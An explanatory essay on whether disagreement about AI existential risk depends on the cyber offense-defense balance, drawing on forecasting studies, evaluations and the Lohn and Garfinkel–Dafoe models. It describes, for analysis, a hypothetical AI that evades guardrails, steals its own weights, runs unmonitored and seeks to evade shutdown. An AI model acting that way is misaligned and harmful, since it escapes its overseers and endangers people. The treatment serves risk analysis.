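# How Much of the Disagreement About AI Catastrophe Depends on Cyber Offense and Defense

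## The disagreement about AI catastrophe and where hacking comes into it

Some people who study artificial intelligence expect it to wipe out humanity or permanently take power from people. Others put the chance of either near zero. The two camps often also disagree about whether AI will let attackers break into almost any computer system or let defenders find and fix the vulnerabilities first. If their disagreement about catastrophe depends on the one about hacking, the evidence on hacking that is now arriving fast could bring them closer together. If it doesn't, they could come to agree entirely about hacking and still be as far apart on catastrophe as before.

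### What the two camps are estimating

In this debate, "catastrophe" is short for existential catastrophe, which means human extinction, or a collapse or loss of power from which humanity never recovers. A cyberattack that cut off a country's electricity for a month would not count unless it led to one of these outcomes. The camps mostly share this definition but disagree about how likely such a catastrophe is. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a Forecasting Research Institute study, brought together 22 forecasters and subject experts. The concerned participants put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the skeptical participants put it at 0.12%. The concerned participants were all subject experts, and most of the skeptics were "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting world events.

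In this debate, "pessimist" and "optimist" refer only to whether someone gives catastrophe a high or low probability. Otto Barten, who campaigns for an international AI safety treaty, observes that many of the most worried people also have the highest expectations of AI's future capabilities, and that many of the unworried are unimpressed by AI.

### Weights, alignment, misuse and takeover

Developers build a modern AI model by arranging billions of numbers in a repetitive mathematical structure, then running an algorithm that adjusts those numbers over months as it processes trillions of words. The final numbers, called weights, determine how the model behaves, but nobody can look at 500 billion of them and work out what behavior they encode (Kraus 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). Because the weights are data, anyone with a copy can run the model on suitable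 computers, so they are the thing most worth stealing from an AI company. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and these are called open-weight models.

Alignment means making an AI system have the goals and behavior its developers intend. A misaligned system doesn't have to be malicious or feel anything. The chess program Stockfish guards its queen and lays traps because those moves lead to wins, and people describe it as wanting to win. The worry is that a far more capable system could, in the same mechanical way, pursue an odd goal it picked up in training.

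The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) classifies cyberattacks and biological weapons under malicious use, and loss of control under malfunctions. Malicious use, or misuse, is harm that people do deliberately with AI. It does not require misalignment, because an AI that does exactly what its user asks is dangerous if the user wants to kill people. Loss of control means that an AI system operates outside the authority of its developer or operator. This can be minor, such as an unauthorized copy running on a rented server and doing little. In a takeover, which is much more serious, AI systems gain lasting power over humanity against its will.

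Hacking could play a part in any of these. A government or a criminal group could steal a model's weights and remove its safeguards. People could use AI to attack power grids, banks and hospitals all at once. A model could break out of its developer's network. An AI trying to take over could seize computers and money as a first step. These are pathways, or routes from advanced AI to catastrophe, and they depend on break-ins to different degrees.

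### Three open questions in the case for doom

Kraus's essay reviews *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), the best-known statement of the pessimists' case. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote it, are respectively a co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence, an AI smarter than humanity collectively, with anything like present methods, everyone on Earth will die. Yudkowsky once told a newspaper columnist that the columnist had a 99.5% chance of dying at the hands of AI. Kraus finds such confidence premature, because the argument depends on three questions that nobody has settled:

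- How hard is alignment?
- Would a misaligned AI actually succeed in overthrowing humanity?
- What will happen before the first superhuman AI exists?

The dispute over how hard alignment is has little to do with hacking. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which selected humans for survival and reproduction but produced humans who crave ice cream. They argue that training an AI to be helpful could likewise leave it with goals nobody chose. Kraus replies that evolution had no engineers who could pause it, test the results and make changes, and that AI systems may themselves speed up alignment research. The book compares alignment to cybersecurity, since in both fields a defense has to hold against an intelligent adversary searching for the rare case the designers missed. But this is only an analogy, and even if every computer were impossible to break into, people would still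 not know what goals a superintelligence would have.

Whether a misaligned AI would succeed is a separate question. Yudkowsky and Soares tell a story about an AI named Sable that gets around its safety guardrails, secretly steals its own weights and runs a copy that nobody is monitoring. It gains access to biology laboratories and starts a pandemic. Then it improves itself into a superintelligence and invents microscopic factories that copy themselves. Kraus reads the story as a list of places where Sable might have failed. Sable might have struggled to steal its weights if the AI company had tightened its security, and to start the pandemic if the laboratories had done the same.

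Security therefore matters most in the early part of the story, while Sable is still weak enough to stop. The later steps depend on biology, manufacturing and the speed of scientific discovery. Kraus has separate doubts about those steps, and most of them would remain even if computers were more secure. Self-copying factories may be very hard to invent, even for a mind somewhat better than any human's. Billions of people, and perhaps billions of other capable AI agents, might resist. Cheap AI monitors might read Sable's memory and messages and catch it scheming.

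Kraus objects that the book shows society failing to notice the danger in the years before superhuman AI. In the book's story, Sable's makers do no real safety testing, and intelligence agencies that detect Sable's cyberattacks blame human hackers. Kraus instead expects visible disruptions in those years, which could alarm the public and lead governments to act. Hacking affects this disagreement only indirectly. A run of damaging AI-driven attacks would show that attackers have the upper hand, but it might also provoke regulation that prevents something worse.

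### Whether the offense-defense balance is a crux

A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's view of a larger question. Suppose two people disagree about whether to buy a house, and each would change their mind if they turned out to be wrong about its foundations. The foundations are a crux for both, so it makes sense to hire a surveyor. If one of them objects to the neighborhood instead, the surveyor's report will not settle the disagreement.

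One possible source of the disagreement is the offense-defense balance, which compares how much attackers must spend to succeed with how much defenders must spend to stop them. *Would AI technology favor offense or defense in a conflict?* illustrates it with a medieval castle, which took many more soldiers to capture than to hold. In *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, O'Keefe cautions that people often forget that the balance describes a particular pair of opponents contesting a particular thing. It is not a property of the whole world, like the amount of carbon dioxide in the air. The cyber balance is the same comparison for attacks on computer systems, and it too can differ from one target to the next.

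Several writers say that the risk of catastrophe depends heavily on the balance between offense and defense. Herd (2024), in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, argues that developers will probably learn to make AI follow orders, but that this may not save anyone. In Herd's view, as more people command AIs that can improve themselves, someone will eventually tell an AI to hide, grow stronger and take over, and whoever attacks first probably wins. A reader replied that the offense-defense balance was "such a giant crux for me", and that plausible arguments for defense winning would lead to quite different actions. Barten also lists the balance among the main open questions, alongside whether AI will become capable of takeover at all. O'Keefe makes a similar point about misaligned AI, arguing that if humans can defend themselves against such a system, its existence need not mean their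 extinction.

Others think the balance matters less. One commenter under O'Keefe's essay points out that weapons able to ruin the planet for present civilization already exist, and that the only defense so far has been to persuade people not to use them. The commenter also thinks human wars are a poor guide, because a human victor wants somewhere habitable to live afterwards and an AI might not care. According to a footnote to the answer with the castle example, a misaligned superhuman AI would probably be so far ahead of humanity technologically that people would learn little from the usual comparison of attack and defense.

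These objections are strongest if the AI is vastly superhuman. If it is only somewhat beyond human ability, the cost of defense could decide the outcome. A reply to the commenter notes that anyone worried about AIs using nuclear weapons has to ask when humans could keep an AI from taking over the command systems. That is largely a question about hacking, so even the objection about existing weapons depends partly on the balance between offense and defense. Whether that balance is a crux for someone therefore depends on how powerful an AI they have in mind.

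The people who call the offense-defense balance a giant crux mean the balance in general, across biology, robotics, weapons and persuasion as well as computers. Herd grants that AI might improve network security but thinks this would not be enough, because an AI could retreat to hidden factories and develop new weapons there. Another reader of that essay doubted that the world favors attackers so heavily, and named biotechnology as the field that comes closest. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* states that attackers defeat the defense as a whole if they can win in any single domain that is enough for takeover. On that reasoning, secure computers would protect humanity only if defenders could also hold every other such domain.

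Still, there are good reasons to single out computers. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, notes that cyberspace connects to nearly all of society's systems, and that AI, being digital itself, should affect the balance between offense and defense more directly there than elsewhere. An attacker who controls enough computers may also gain access to other domains. Barten suspects that an AI able to take over the internet might be able to take over the world, but adds that some people do not believe this. The disagreement is therefore partly about software and partly about how much of the physical world can be controlled through computers.

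### What AI can do in cyberspace in late 2026

AI models can now break into a well-secured company network without human help, at least when no human is guarding it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the government, built a simulated network called Zero Energy with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. As recently as April, the news was that a model could finish AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168, according to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Zorz also notes that AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no security team watched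 or responded, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better start than AISI intended. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) quotes the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cybersecurity agency, as warning that the result does not prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organization, though the agency expects open-weight models to reach comparable ability during 2027. Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also got into real systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials, according to Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026). Defenders are also using AI to find and fix flaws faster than ever, and in early November experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploit such flaws, according to Martin's *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks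 in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026).

### The question about the estimates

A forecaster cannot turn a result like Zero Energy directly into a probability of extinction. One person at 20% may get most of that figure from scenarios that begin with stolen model weights or a crippled power grid, while another may be thinking mostly of an AI that has no need to hack because people have already given it access. The part of an estimate that depends on successful hacking is its cyber-dependent share, and proof that defenders will win would directly lower only that part. An optimist at 0.12% has almost no room to go lower, so for them such proof would matter mainly if it showed that attackers will win. If everyone learned which side advanced AI will favor in cyberspace, for which targets and by what date, which estimates of catastrophe would change, and by how much?

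## What a settled answer on cyber offense and defense would say

Nobody can settle the claim that "attackers win" until the people making it say whose systems and which attackers they mean, by what date and for how long. Two people could both accept the claim, but one might mean that criminals will be able to extort money from most hospitals next year, and the other that no AI company will ever keep its model weights safe from a determined government.

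### What the balance measures

The comparison of attackers' and defenders' costs comes from the study of war. Glaser and Kaufmann's *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* expresses it as a ratio. If an attacker needs $3 million worth of forces to take territory defended by $1 million worth, the balance is 3 to 1.

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, point out that a fixed three-to-one ratio implies that $6 million would be just enough to defeat $2 million, and that there is no general reason why this should be true. They start instead from a function, F(A, D), which gives the success an attacker can expect after investing A against a defender who has invested D. The function determines how much the attacker must invest, relative to the defender, to reach a given level of success. This ratio may change as the defender invests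 more. Because it also differs from one contest to another, they think it is sometimes better to speak of "an" offense-defense balance than of "the" balance.

Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, notes that besides cost, people use "offense-defense balance" to refer to the damage attackers do, their power to coerce a stronger opponent, and the inconvenience of security, such as having to remember thirty passwords. The costs are also uncertain, since estimates for offensive operations vary by a factor of a million.

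### Whose systems, which attackers, and when

An AI laboratory, a power grid and an ordinary firm have different things to lose. Once someone has copied a laboratory's weights, the laboratory can't make them secret again, so a single success may be enough for the attacker. A grid operator can restore power after a break-in, so the attacker has to do much more to cause lasting harm. Large firms can also pay skilled teams to watch their networks around the clock, but Lohn observes that much critical infrastructure belongs to small organizations that can't. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) extends the point to countries, which could face attackers with the best AI while price or another state's export rules keep it from their defenders.

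Attackers range from governments with large teams and secret tools to thrill seekers running programs that other people wrote. AI that works like an expert hacker gives a terrorist group expertise it never had, while a government already employs such experts. The claim that AI favors attackers could therefore be true of terrorists but nearly false of governments. The balance also depends on who can get the AI. If only a few companies offer capable models, they can turn away some customers, but they lose that control once the weights are public. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats the balance as partly a result of choices about access, research funding and deployment standards, so forecasting the balance partly means forecasting those choices.

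A settled answer would also have to specify a time period. Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, whose argument Martin reports, thinks attackers can currently use AI more freely than defenders can. An attacker's program gets a clear signal of success, because an exploit either works or it doesn't. Defenders often have no such signal, and they make their changes on live systems, where a faulty patch can cut off a company's staff just as an attack would. A person therefore has to weigh each change and take responsibility for it.

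In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, expects defense to dominate in the long run but calls the transition "fraught". Both can be true, because attackers could have the advantage for several years and then lose it. The long-run outcome would therefore do little to reassure someone worried about a catastrophe during those years.

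### Forty-four effects and no single answer

Lohn's review is the fullest attempt to work out what AI will change. Lohn collected nine arguments that offense has the advantage and nine that defense has it from earlier writing on cyber conflict. Some are near opposites, such as the arguments that attackers need to succeed only once and that they must get through every layer of defense. Others are that attackers choose when and whom to strike, and that defenders design the network and can monitor it. Lohn then considered how AI might strengthen or weaken each of these arguments and 48 other propositions about cyber conflict, and arrived at 44 expected effects.

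One effect of AI is that there will be more to defend. People are using it to write more code and are building AI components into their products, and attackers can often manipulate those components. Recovering from an attack also gets harder when companies remove the manual controls that staff used to fall back on.

AI can also do the tedious work that defenders neglect. The main American guidance on securing information systems is almost 500 pages long, and much of the work it prescribes takes time but isn't difficult. A small organization could use AI to do that work and to review old code that no human has the time or interest to check. Lohn expects this to help small organizations more than large technology companies, which already have skilled teams.

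AI speeds up both finding vulnerabilities and writing patches, but writing the patch has rarely been the slow part. Organizations delay installing updates because an update may force a restart or break something else. Lohn therefore sees more to gain from using AI to test updates than to write them. Some hardware flaws have no easy fix, and finding those faster may help only the attacker.

During an intrusion, defenders may have the better AI because they can run a large model on their own machines and give it whatever data they like. The attacker's AI must either run on the computing power it can use on the victim's machines without being noticed, or exchange data with a distant server, which may alert the defender.

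Finally, if AI lets an attacker run many more independent operations, the attacker can be more confident that at least one will work. That would make cyberattacks more useful to governments, which have hesitated to rely on them for important objectives because the results were uncertain. More attempts would also mean more accidents, including attacks that spread to the wrong victims or provoke a stronger response than anyone wanted.

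Counting the effects on each side would not give an answer, because they differ greatly in importance. Lohn words seven of the 44 effects so that they could go either way, for example that AI may make code "more or less secure". Lohn concludes that there is no single answer, and assesses only which way AI might shift the balance, not which side is ahead today. This distinction matters for the claim that "attackers win", because AI could help attackers more than defenders and still leave a well-defended laboratory very hard to steal from. Lohn was also writing when AI was usually too unreliable to work unsupervised. Some models can now break into a hardened test network without human help, so the effects Lohn expected from independent AI are much nearer.

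### When more effort helps attackers and when it helps defenders

Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that as both sides invest more, the attacker benefits at first and the defender benefits later. They begin with a country building a wall along its border. Half a wall is worth much less than half as much as a whole one, because the attacker can go around it. While investment is low, extra resources on both sides help the attacker exploit the gaps. Once the defender has enough resources to cover the whole border, further investment favors defense. They find the same pattern in the search for software flaws, and suggest that better search tools act like larger investments by both sides.

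Suppose a program has N flaws, and each side independently finds any given flaw with probability p. The attacker can use a flaw only if the attacker finds it (probability p) and the defender misses it (probability 1 − p). The expected number of flaws that only the attacker knows, which security researchers call zero days, is therefore N·p·(1 − p). For a program with 100 flaws, the results are as follows:

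| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Expected flaws only the attacker knows | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 25 | over 99.9% |
| 0.9 | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 0.99 | about 1 | 63% |
| 0.999 | about 0.1 | 10% |

When both sides search badly, they mostly find different flaws. At p = 0.1 the attacker finds ten, and the defender removes only one of them. If better tools raise p for both sides, the number of flaws left to the attacker rises to a peak of 25, when each side finds half the flaws, and then falls as the defender gets close to finding them all.

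The last column, calculated as 1 − [1 − p(1 − p)]^N, is less reassuring for defenders. Even when the defender finds 99 flaws in every 100, the attacker has a 63% chance of knowing at least one that the defender missed. If one break-in is enough to compromise a target, its defense has to be almost perfect before the attacker has no way in.

Attackers and defenders may not put in equal effort. If the attacker finds each of N flaws with probability a and the defender with probability d, the attacker can expect to have N·a·(1 − d) flaws to use. With 100 flaws, that is 81 if a is 0.9 and d is 0.1, but only one if the numbers are reversed. Which side gets better tools first can therefore matter more than how good the tools are. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that defense also benefits when the two sides find more of the same flaws. This overlap may be greater if both sides use similar AI models than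 if they rely on human researchers.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox web browser, is a real example of a defender trying to reach full coverage. Its post *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Firefox's developers fixed 22 security-sensitive bugs found with one Claude model, and then another 271 vulnerabilities found with an early version of the more capable Claude Mythos Preview. According to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos*, Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, called the defects "finite" and believes defenders can at last find them all. He is in effect predicting that defenders will reach the lower rows of the table, but the numbers do not yet show that Firefox has done so. If the later flaws were already in the code during the first search, that search caught at most about one in thirteen, and nobody knows how many more a still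 better model would find.

### What the simple model leaves out

The model assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search, but software companies ship new code constantly. Garfinkel and Dafoe say defense would clearly come out ahead if defenders could find most of their flaws faster than new ones appear. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) gives an example in which AI quadruples both the rate at which vulnerabilities appear and the rate of attack. If defenders do not use AI and their resources stay the same, the expected number of open vulnerabilities grows substantially.

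The model also treats a flaw as harmless the moment the defender finds it. In practice somebody has to write a fix, and users have to install it. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agrees with Mozilla that the technology favors defenders, but only if they can patch and get the patches to users quickly. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) treats finding flaws and fixing them as separate bottlenecks, and the number of attackers going after a vulnerability can grow for as long as it stays open. In one scenario, defenders speed up patching enough but still fall behind because they find flaws too slowly.

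Attackers may give up before defenders have fixed every flaw. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) assumes that an attacker compares the value of a break-in with the cost of searching for one. The attacker stops searching once the defender's discovery rate multiplied by the repair rate passes a threshold, so a defender who repairs twice as fast can deter the attacker with half the discovery rate. But the threshold is inversely proportional to the attacker's search costs. If AI cut those costs to a tenth, defenders would need to raise the product tenfold, for instance by making both discovery and repair a little over three times faster. An attacker who places a very high value on success, such as a government trying to steal a rival's model weights, would also be much harder to deter than a thief looking for any profitable victim.

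Many break-ins don't require an undiscovered software flaw, or zero day. An attacker with a stolen password can log in like an employee, and perfect software would not stop that. Even after finding a way in, most attackers still have to move through the network and reach something valuable, and defenders may detect and stop them first. The number of zero days therefore sets neither a minimum nor a maximum on the number of successful attacks. Even software with a mathematical proof of security depends on assumptions about its hardware and users, which attackers can try to break instead.

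### Whether the balance ever changes much

All of this assumes that a new technology can shift the balance much. Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, doubts it. Since the 1970s, computing has become about ten million times cheaper and the internet and smartphones have arrived, yet cyberattacks have neither died out nor overwhelmed the economy. The share of people who die in war shows almost no long-run trend between 1400 and 2013, although warfare went from swords to airstrikes. Tabarrok suggests that most attackers also have something to defend. Hackers, for example, need good security of their own, so a technology that makes hacking easier also puts them at risk.

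*A theory of equilibrium in the offense defense balance* adds an economic reason for stability. If $10,000 worth of drones could destroy a $10 billion aircraft carrier, the navy would pay for any protection that cost less than its carriers were worth. Owners can afford to spend more on protecting more valuable targets, so a new weapon ends up doing less damage than it would if defenses stayed the same.

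The historical evidence is weaker than it looks. In a comment on Tabarrok's essay, Ben Stewart argues that castles, cannons and machine guns did shift the balance between offense and defense, and that war deaths are a poor measure of it because so much else affects them. A strong defense can raise the death toll by prolonging wars, as in the First World War. Another commenter doubts that cyber is a good example, since so little about offensive operations is public. The explanation that attackers are also defenders fails for someone who wants to destroy everything, as Wei Dai points out in the same discussion.

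The argument about spending is stronger, but it applies only when defenders have time and money. A navy can pay for new defenses, while a hospital with old computers may not be able to, even if a break-in would cost it more than the protection.

The biggest difficulty for both arguments is speed. Opponents can keep pace when the balance shifts slowly compared with the time they need to adapt, but a sudden shift may let one side win before the other has responded. Another comment under Tabarrok's essay suggests this could happen in computer security because defenders may patch with a roughly fixed delay. Suppose they always need 30 days to install a fix. If attackers need 60 days to turn a published flaw into a working attack, the delay does no harm. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the same delay leaves the system open to attack for 29 days. The commenter was not sure this would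 happen, but the example shows how a weakness could go unnoticed through decades of stability and appear only when attacks speed up.

In *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, O'Keefe argues that the pessimists' case does not require offense to have a permanent advantage. Many societies have conquered others during a period of superiority that later ended, and its end did not help the conquered. An AI trying to take over might likewise need only one such period. The historical record gives good reason to expect defenders to respond to AI, but much less reason to expect them to respond in time.

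### The two settled outcomes

A settled answer therefore has to cover the transition as well as the eventual balance between offense and defense. It also has to be about the targets that matter for a catastrophe: AI laboratories, essential services such as power grids and banks, and military command systems.

In the defense-favoring outcome, everyone knows that from now on the defenders of these targets can afford to keep out any attacker, including governments and AI systems better at hacking than any human. If an intruder does get in, the defenders notice and recover before the harm becomes permanent. Ordinary firms may still lose data and money to criminals.

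In the offense-favoring outcome, everyone knows that within a few years an attacker with a modest budget, whether a person or an AI system, will be able to break into most of the same targets. For at least a decade, the targets' defenders will have no affordable way to prevent this, even with the best AI available to them. If defenders catch up after that, the outcome still counts as offense-favoring.

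The real future will probably fall between these two extremes, with some targets secure and others exposed. The extremes are still useful because they show the most that an answer about hacking could change someone's estimate of the chance of catastrophe. If a pessimist puts that chance at 20% in the offense-favoring outcome and 19% in the defense-favoring one, learning which is true could move the estimate by at most one percentage point.

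## How much forecasters say cyber evidence would change their estimates

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2023), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked 22 participants how much learning the answer to each of 37 questions about the future would change their estimates of the chance of AI catastrophe. One question was about cyberattacks, and the typical participant in each camp said the answer would make almost no difference. This suggests that hacking is not a crux for either camp, though the question was about the damage attacks do, not whether attackers or defenders have the advantage.

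### Eight weeks of argument

The organizers deliberately chose people who disagreed. The eleven skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, had each put the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 below 1% in an earlier tournament. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, and the organizers expected them to put the probability of existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended or approved the experts in this group.

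For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the two groups read background material, argued on a forum and met in pairs on video calls, where each person had to summarize the other's view. The median skeptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. By the end, both groups could describe each other's arguments well, but they still disagreed. The skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them credited the attention that governments and the public had begun giving AI after the release of GPT-4. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion in the earlier tournament also did not materially move either side, even with incentives to share good arguments.

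The study defined existential catastrophe as either extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population below one million, or its output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. An AI takeover that left most people alive in a working economy would not count. Partly for this reason, one concerned participant lowered their estimate from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to takeovers that don't soon kill everyone. The results therefore show little about how cyber evidence would affect someone whose main fear is a permanent loss of power.

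Participants and organizers came up with about 250 possible cruxes and turned the most promising into questions, nearly all of them due to resolve by 2030. Participants spent up to ten minutes on each of 33 quick questions and about an hour on each of four others.

### Two measures of a crux

The value of information (VOI) of a question is how far a person expects their estimate to change when they learn the answer. The study illustrates it with someone who puts catastrophe at 20% and gives some event a 35% chance of happening. If it happens, their estimate will rise to 28%. Their estimate if it doesn't happen follows from these numbers, because today's 20% has to be the average of the two later estimates, weighted by how likely each one is:

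0.20 = 0.35 × 0.28 + 0.65 × (estimate if it doesn't happen)

The missing estimate is 15.7%. The researchers did the same with their participants, who stated only what they would think if an event happened.

To measure the size of each change, the researchers used a quantity called Kullback–Leibler divergence, with base-10 logarithms. For an old estimate p and a new estimate q, it is:

D(q, p) = q · log(q/p) + (1 − q) · log[(1 − q)/(1 − p)]

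Suppose a forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to whatever actually happened. D(q, p) is then the improvement they can expect from replacing p with q, if q is right. VOI is the average of the two divergences, again weighted by how likely each answer is:

VOI = P(event) · D(estimate if it happens, estimate now) + P(no event) · D(estimate if it doesn't, estimate now)

In the example, the event's VOI is 0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00266, or about 0.0045. Learning whether the catastrophe itself will happen would have the highest possible VOI, which is 0.217 for a forecaster who gives the catastrophe a 20% chance. The event's VOI is 2.08% of that maximum.

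The researchers chose logarithms because they think a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. Someone who is nearly certain still has little left to learn, so the maximum VOI is only 0.0034 for a person at 0.1%, compared with 0.24 for a person at 25%. The share of the maximum is therefore the fairer way to compare the two camps. For small changes, VOI grows with the square of the change, so a question that would move someone twice as far has about four times the VOI.

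The value of discrimination (VOD) measures how far an answer is likely to bring two people together. For two people with estimates a and b, the study measures their disagreement as D(a, b) + D(b, a), and:

VOD = disagreement now − expected disagreement after the answer

The two people may disagree about how likely each answer is, so the researchers combine their probabilities by taking the geometric mean of their odds. In the study's example, Alice is 99% sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive and Bob is 99% sure it won't, so the combined probability is 50%. Alice puts doom at 60% whether or not AGI arrives. Bob puts it at 1% now, but would say 60% if AGI arrived and 0.4% if it didn't. Their disagreement is 1.28 today, and would be zero if AGI arrived and about 1.53 if it didn't. The VOD is therefore 1.28 − (0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1.53), or about 0.52. A negative VOD would mean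 that learning the answer is expected to increase the disagreement.

### The answer on cyberattacks

The cyberattack question had two conditions, both to be met before 2030: at least half of the ten most expensive cyberattacks had to rely on AI, and an outside breach of a computer system had to kill or injure at least 100 people. The median concerned participant gave a 20% chance that both would be met, and the median skeptic gave 10%.

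The concerned group's median estimate of catastrophe was 21% whether or not the event happened. The skeptics' median was 0.12% if it happened and 0.10% if it didn't. That small difference may come only from taking medians, since the median forecaster may not be the same person in both cases. The skeptics' median value of information (VOI) was exactly zero, which means that at least half of those who answered would not have changed their estimate.

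The concerned group's median VOI was 0.0000034. For someone who puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 21% and gives the event a 20% chance, this corresponds to an estimate of about 21.3% if the event happens and 20.9% if it doesn't. The question ranked 30th of 37 for this group. Across the 121 possible pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant, the median VOD was zero, and no pair had cyberattacks as the question that would most narrow their disagreement.

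Other questions did better. The table gives each group's median estimate of catastrophe after each answer, and the median share of the maximum VOI.

| What happens by 2030 | Concerned, if yes / if no | Skeptics, if yes / if no | Share of maximum VOI, concerned / skeptics |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-reliant cyberattacks and a breach that harms 100 people | 21% / 21% | 0.12% / 0.10% | 0.00% / 0.00% |
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 22.8% | 1.0% / 0.10% | 1.35% / 0.90% |
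| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 6% / 32.4% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 2.43% / 0.00% |
| Experts agree on a solution to alignment in principle | 2% / 23.8% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 1.51% / 0.01% |
| Major powers declare war on each other | 40% / 18.9% | 0.20% / 0.12% | 2.04% / 0.00% |
| Superforecasters expect technology that could cause extinction | 25% / 25% | 0.75% / 0.19% | 0.00% / 0.45% |
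| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 28% / 16.7% | 1.0% / 0.02% | 0.43% / 1.15% |

Concerned participants most wanted to know about alignment, while skeptics wanted to know about lethal technologies because they doubted that anything could kill everyone in a short time. For both groups, the best question that would resolve by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants probably assumed that if people whose reasoning they trusted had changed their minds, convincing evidence must have turned up. They doubt that participants meant to copy their peers.

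The question expected to narrow the gap between the camps most was whether METR, an organization then called ARC Evals that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that leading models could plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside the laboratory. For the median pair, a skeptic at 0.2% and a concerned participant at 22.9%, the gap would grow from 22.7 points to about 30 if the answer was yes and shrink to about 19 if it was no. Between them they gave yes a 22% chance. The study reports an expected gap of 21.5 points, which comes from applying the roughly 5% fall in divergence to the original gap. Averaging the two later gaps directly gives 21.7 points. Either way, the expected reduction is only about one point out of 23, and most of it would come from concerned participants lowering their estimates if the testers found no such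 abilities.

Hacking is part of that question too, since a model could break into other computers to keep running while people try to shut it down. Another question was whether developers would try to disable an expensive model after it had sought power, and the list of qualifying behavior included autonomous hacking and getting into the control systems of infrastructure. The concerned forecasters' median estimates were 30% if this happened and 18% if it didn't. Hacking was one of many items on the list, so nobody can tell how much it contributed to the difference. But the contrast with the cyberattack question suggests that forecasters care more about what an AI does on its own initiative than about how much damage people do with it.

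### Why harm is a poor measure of the balance

The answer to the cyberattack question could be yes even if defenses were strong. Criminals might use AI in most of their big thefts only because everyone uses AI for everything. An attack on a hospital could injure 100 patients while every AI laboratory and power grid stayed secure, and the part of the question about deaths and injuries did not require the attacker to use AI. The answer could also be no even if defenses were weak, since a government could copy the weights of every leading model without hurting anyone or causing a loss large enough to make the list of expensive attacks.

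Forecasters could believe that the offense-defense balance strongly affects the risk of catastrophe and still barely change their estimates after the cyberattack question resolves, because the question is only weakly linked to the balance. An invented forecaster might put the chance of catastrophe at 30% if offense is favored and 12% if defense is, and think the two equally likely, which gives an estimate today of 21%. They might also think the question would resolve yes 21% of the time if offense is favored and 19% of the time if defense is. A yes would then be very weak evidence about the balance, and their estimate would be 21.5% after a yes and 20.9% after a no. That is close to what the concerned group reported.

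If the same person thought a yes was three times as likely when offense is favored (30% against 10%), their estimate would be 25.5% after a yes and 19.9% after a no. The study would have detected a difference of that size. Its result therefore rules out that the typical concerned participant both gave the balance a great deal of weight in their estimate and saw costly attacks as good evidence about it, but it cannot show which of the two is false.

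### Ten-minute answers

Participants answered only the quick version of the cyberattack question. More time might have changed their estimates considerably, as it did for a question about two AI-caused disasters within three years of each other, with the larger killing at least 100,000 people or doing at least $10 billion of damage. When participants had ten minutes, the concerned group's median estimate of catastrophe was 37% if the disasters happened and 23% if they didn't. When participants spent about an hour on nearly the same question, the estimate if the disasters happened fell to 17%, below the figure for no disasters. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%.

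The small groups add to the uncertainty. When the researchers repeatedly drew new samples of eleven from their participants, a few questions stayed near the top, but the order of many others depended largely on chance, so the exact rank of the cyberattack question is unreliable. There is less doubt that most participants thought the question unimportant, since so many would not have changed their estimates at all.

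### Causes and evidence

An event can change someone's estimate of catastrophe through what it causes (a causal update) or through what it reveals about the world (an evidential update). For example, learning that a friend has started chemotherapy makes people more worried because it reveals that the friend has cancer, even though the treatment improves the friend's chances.

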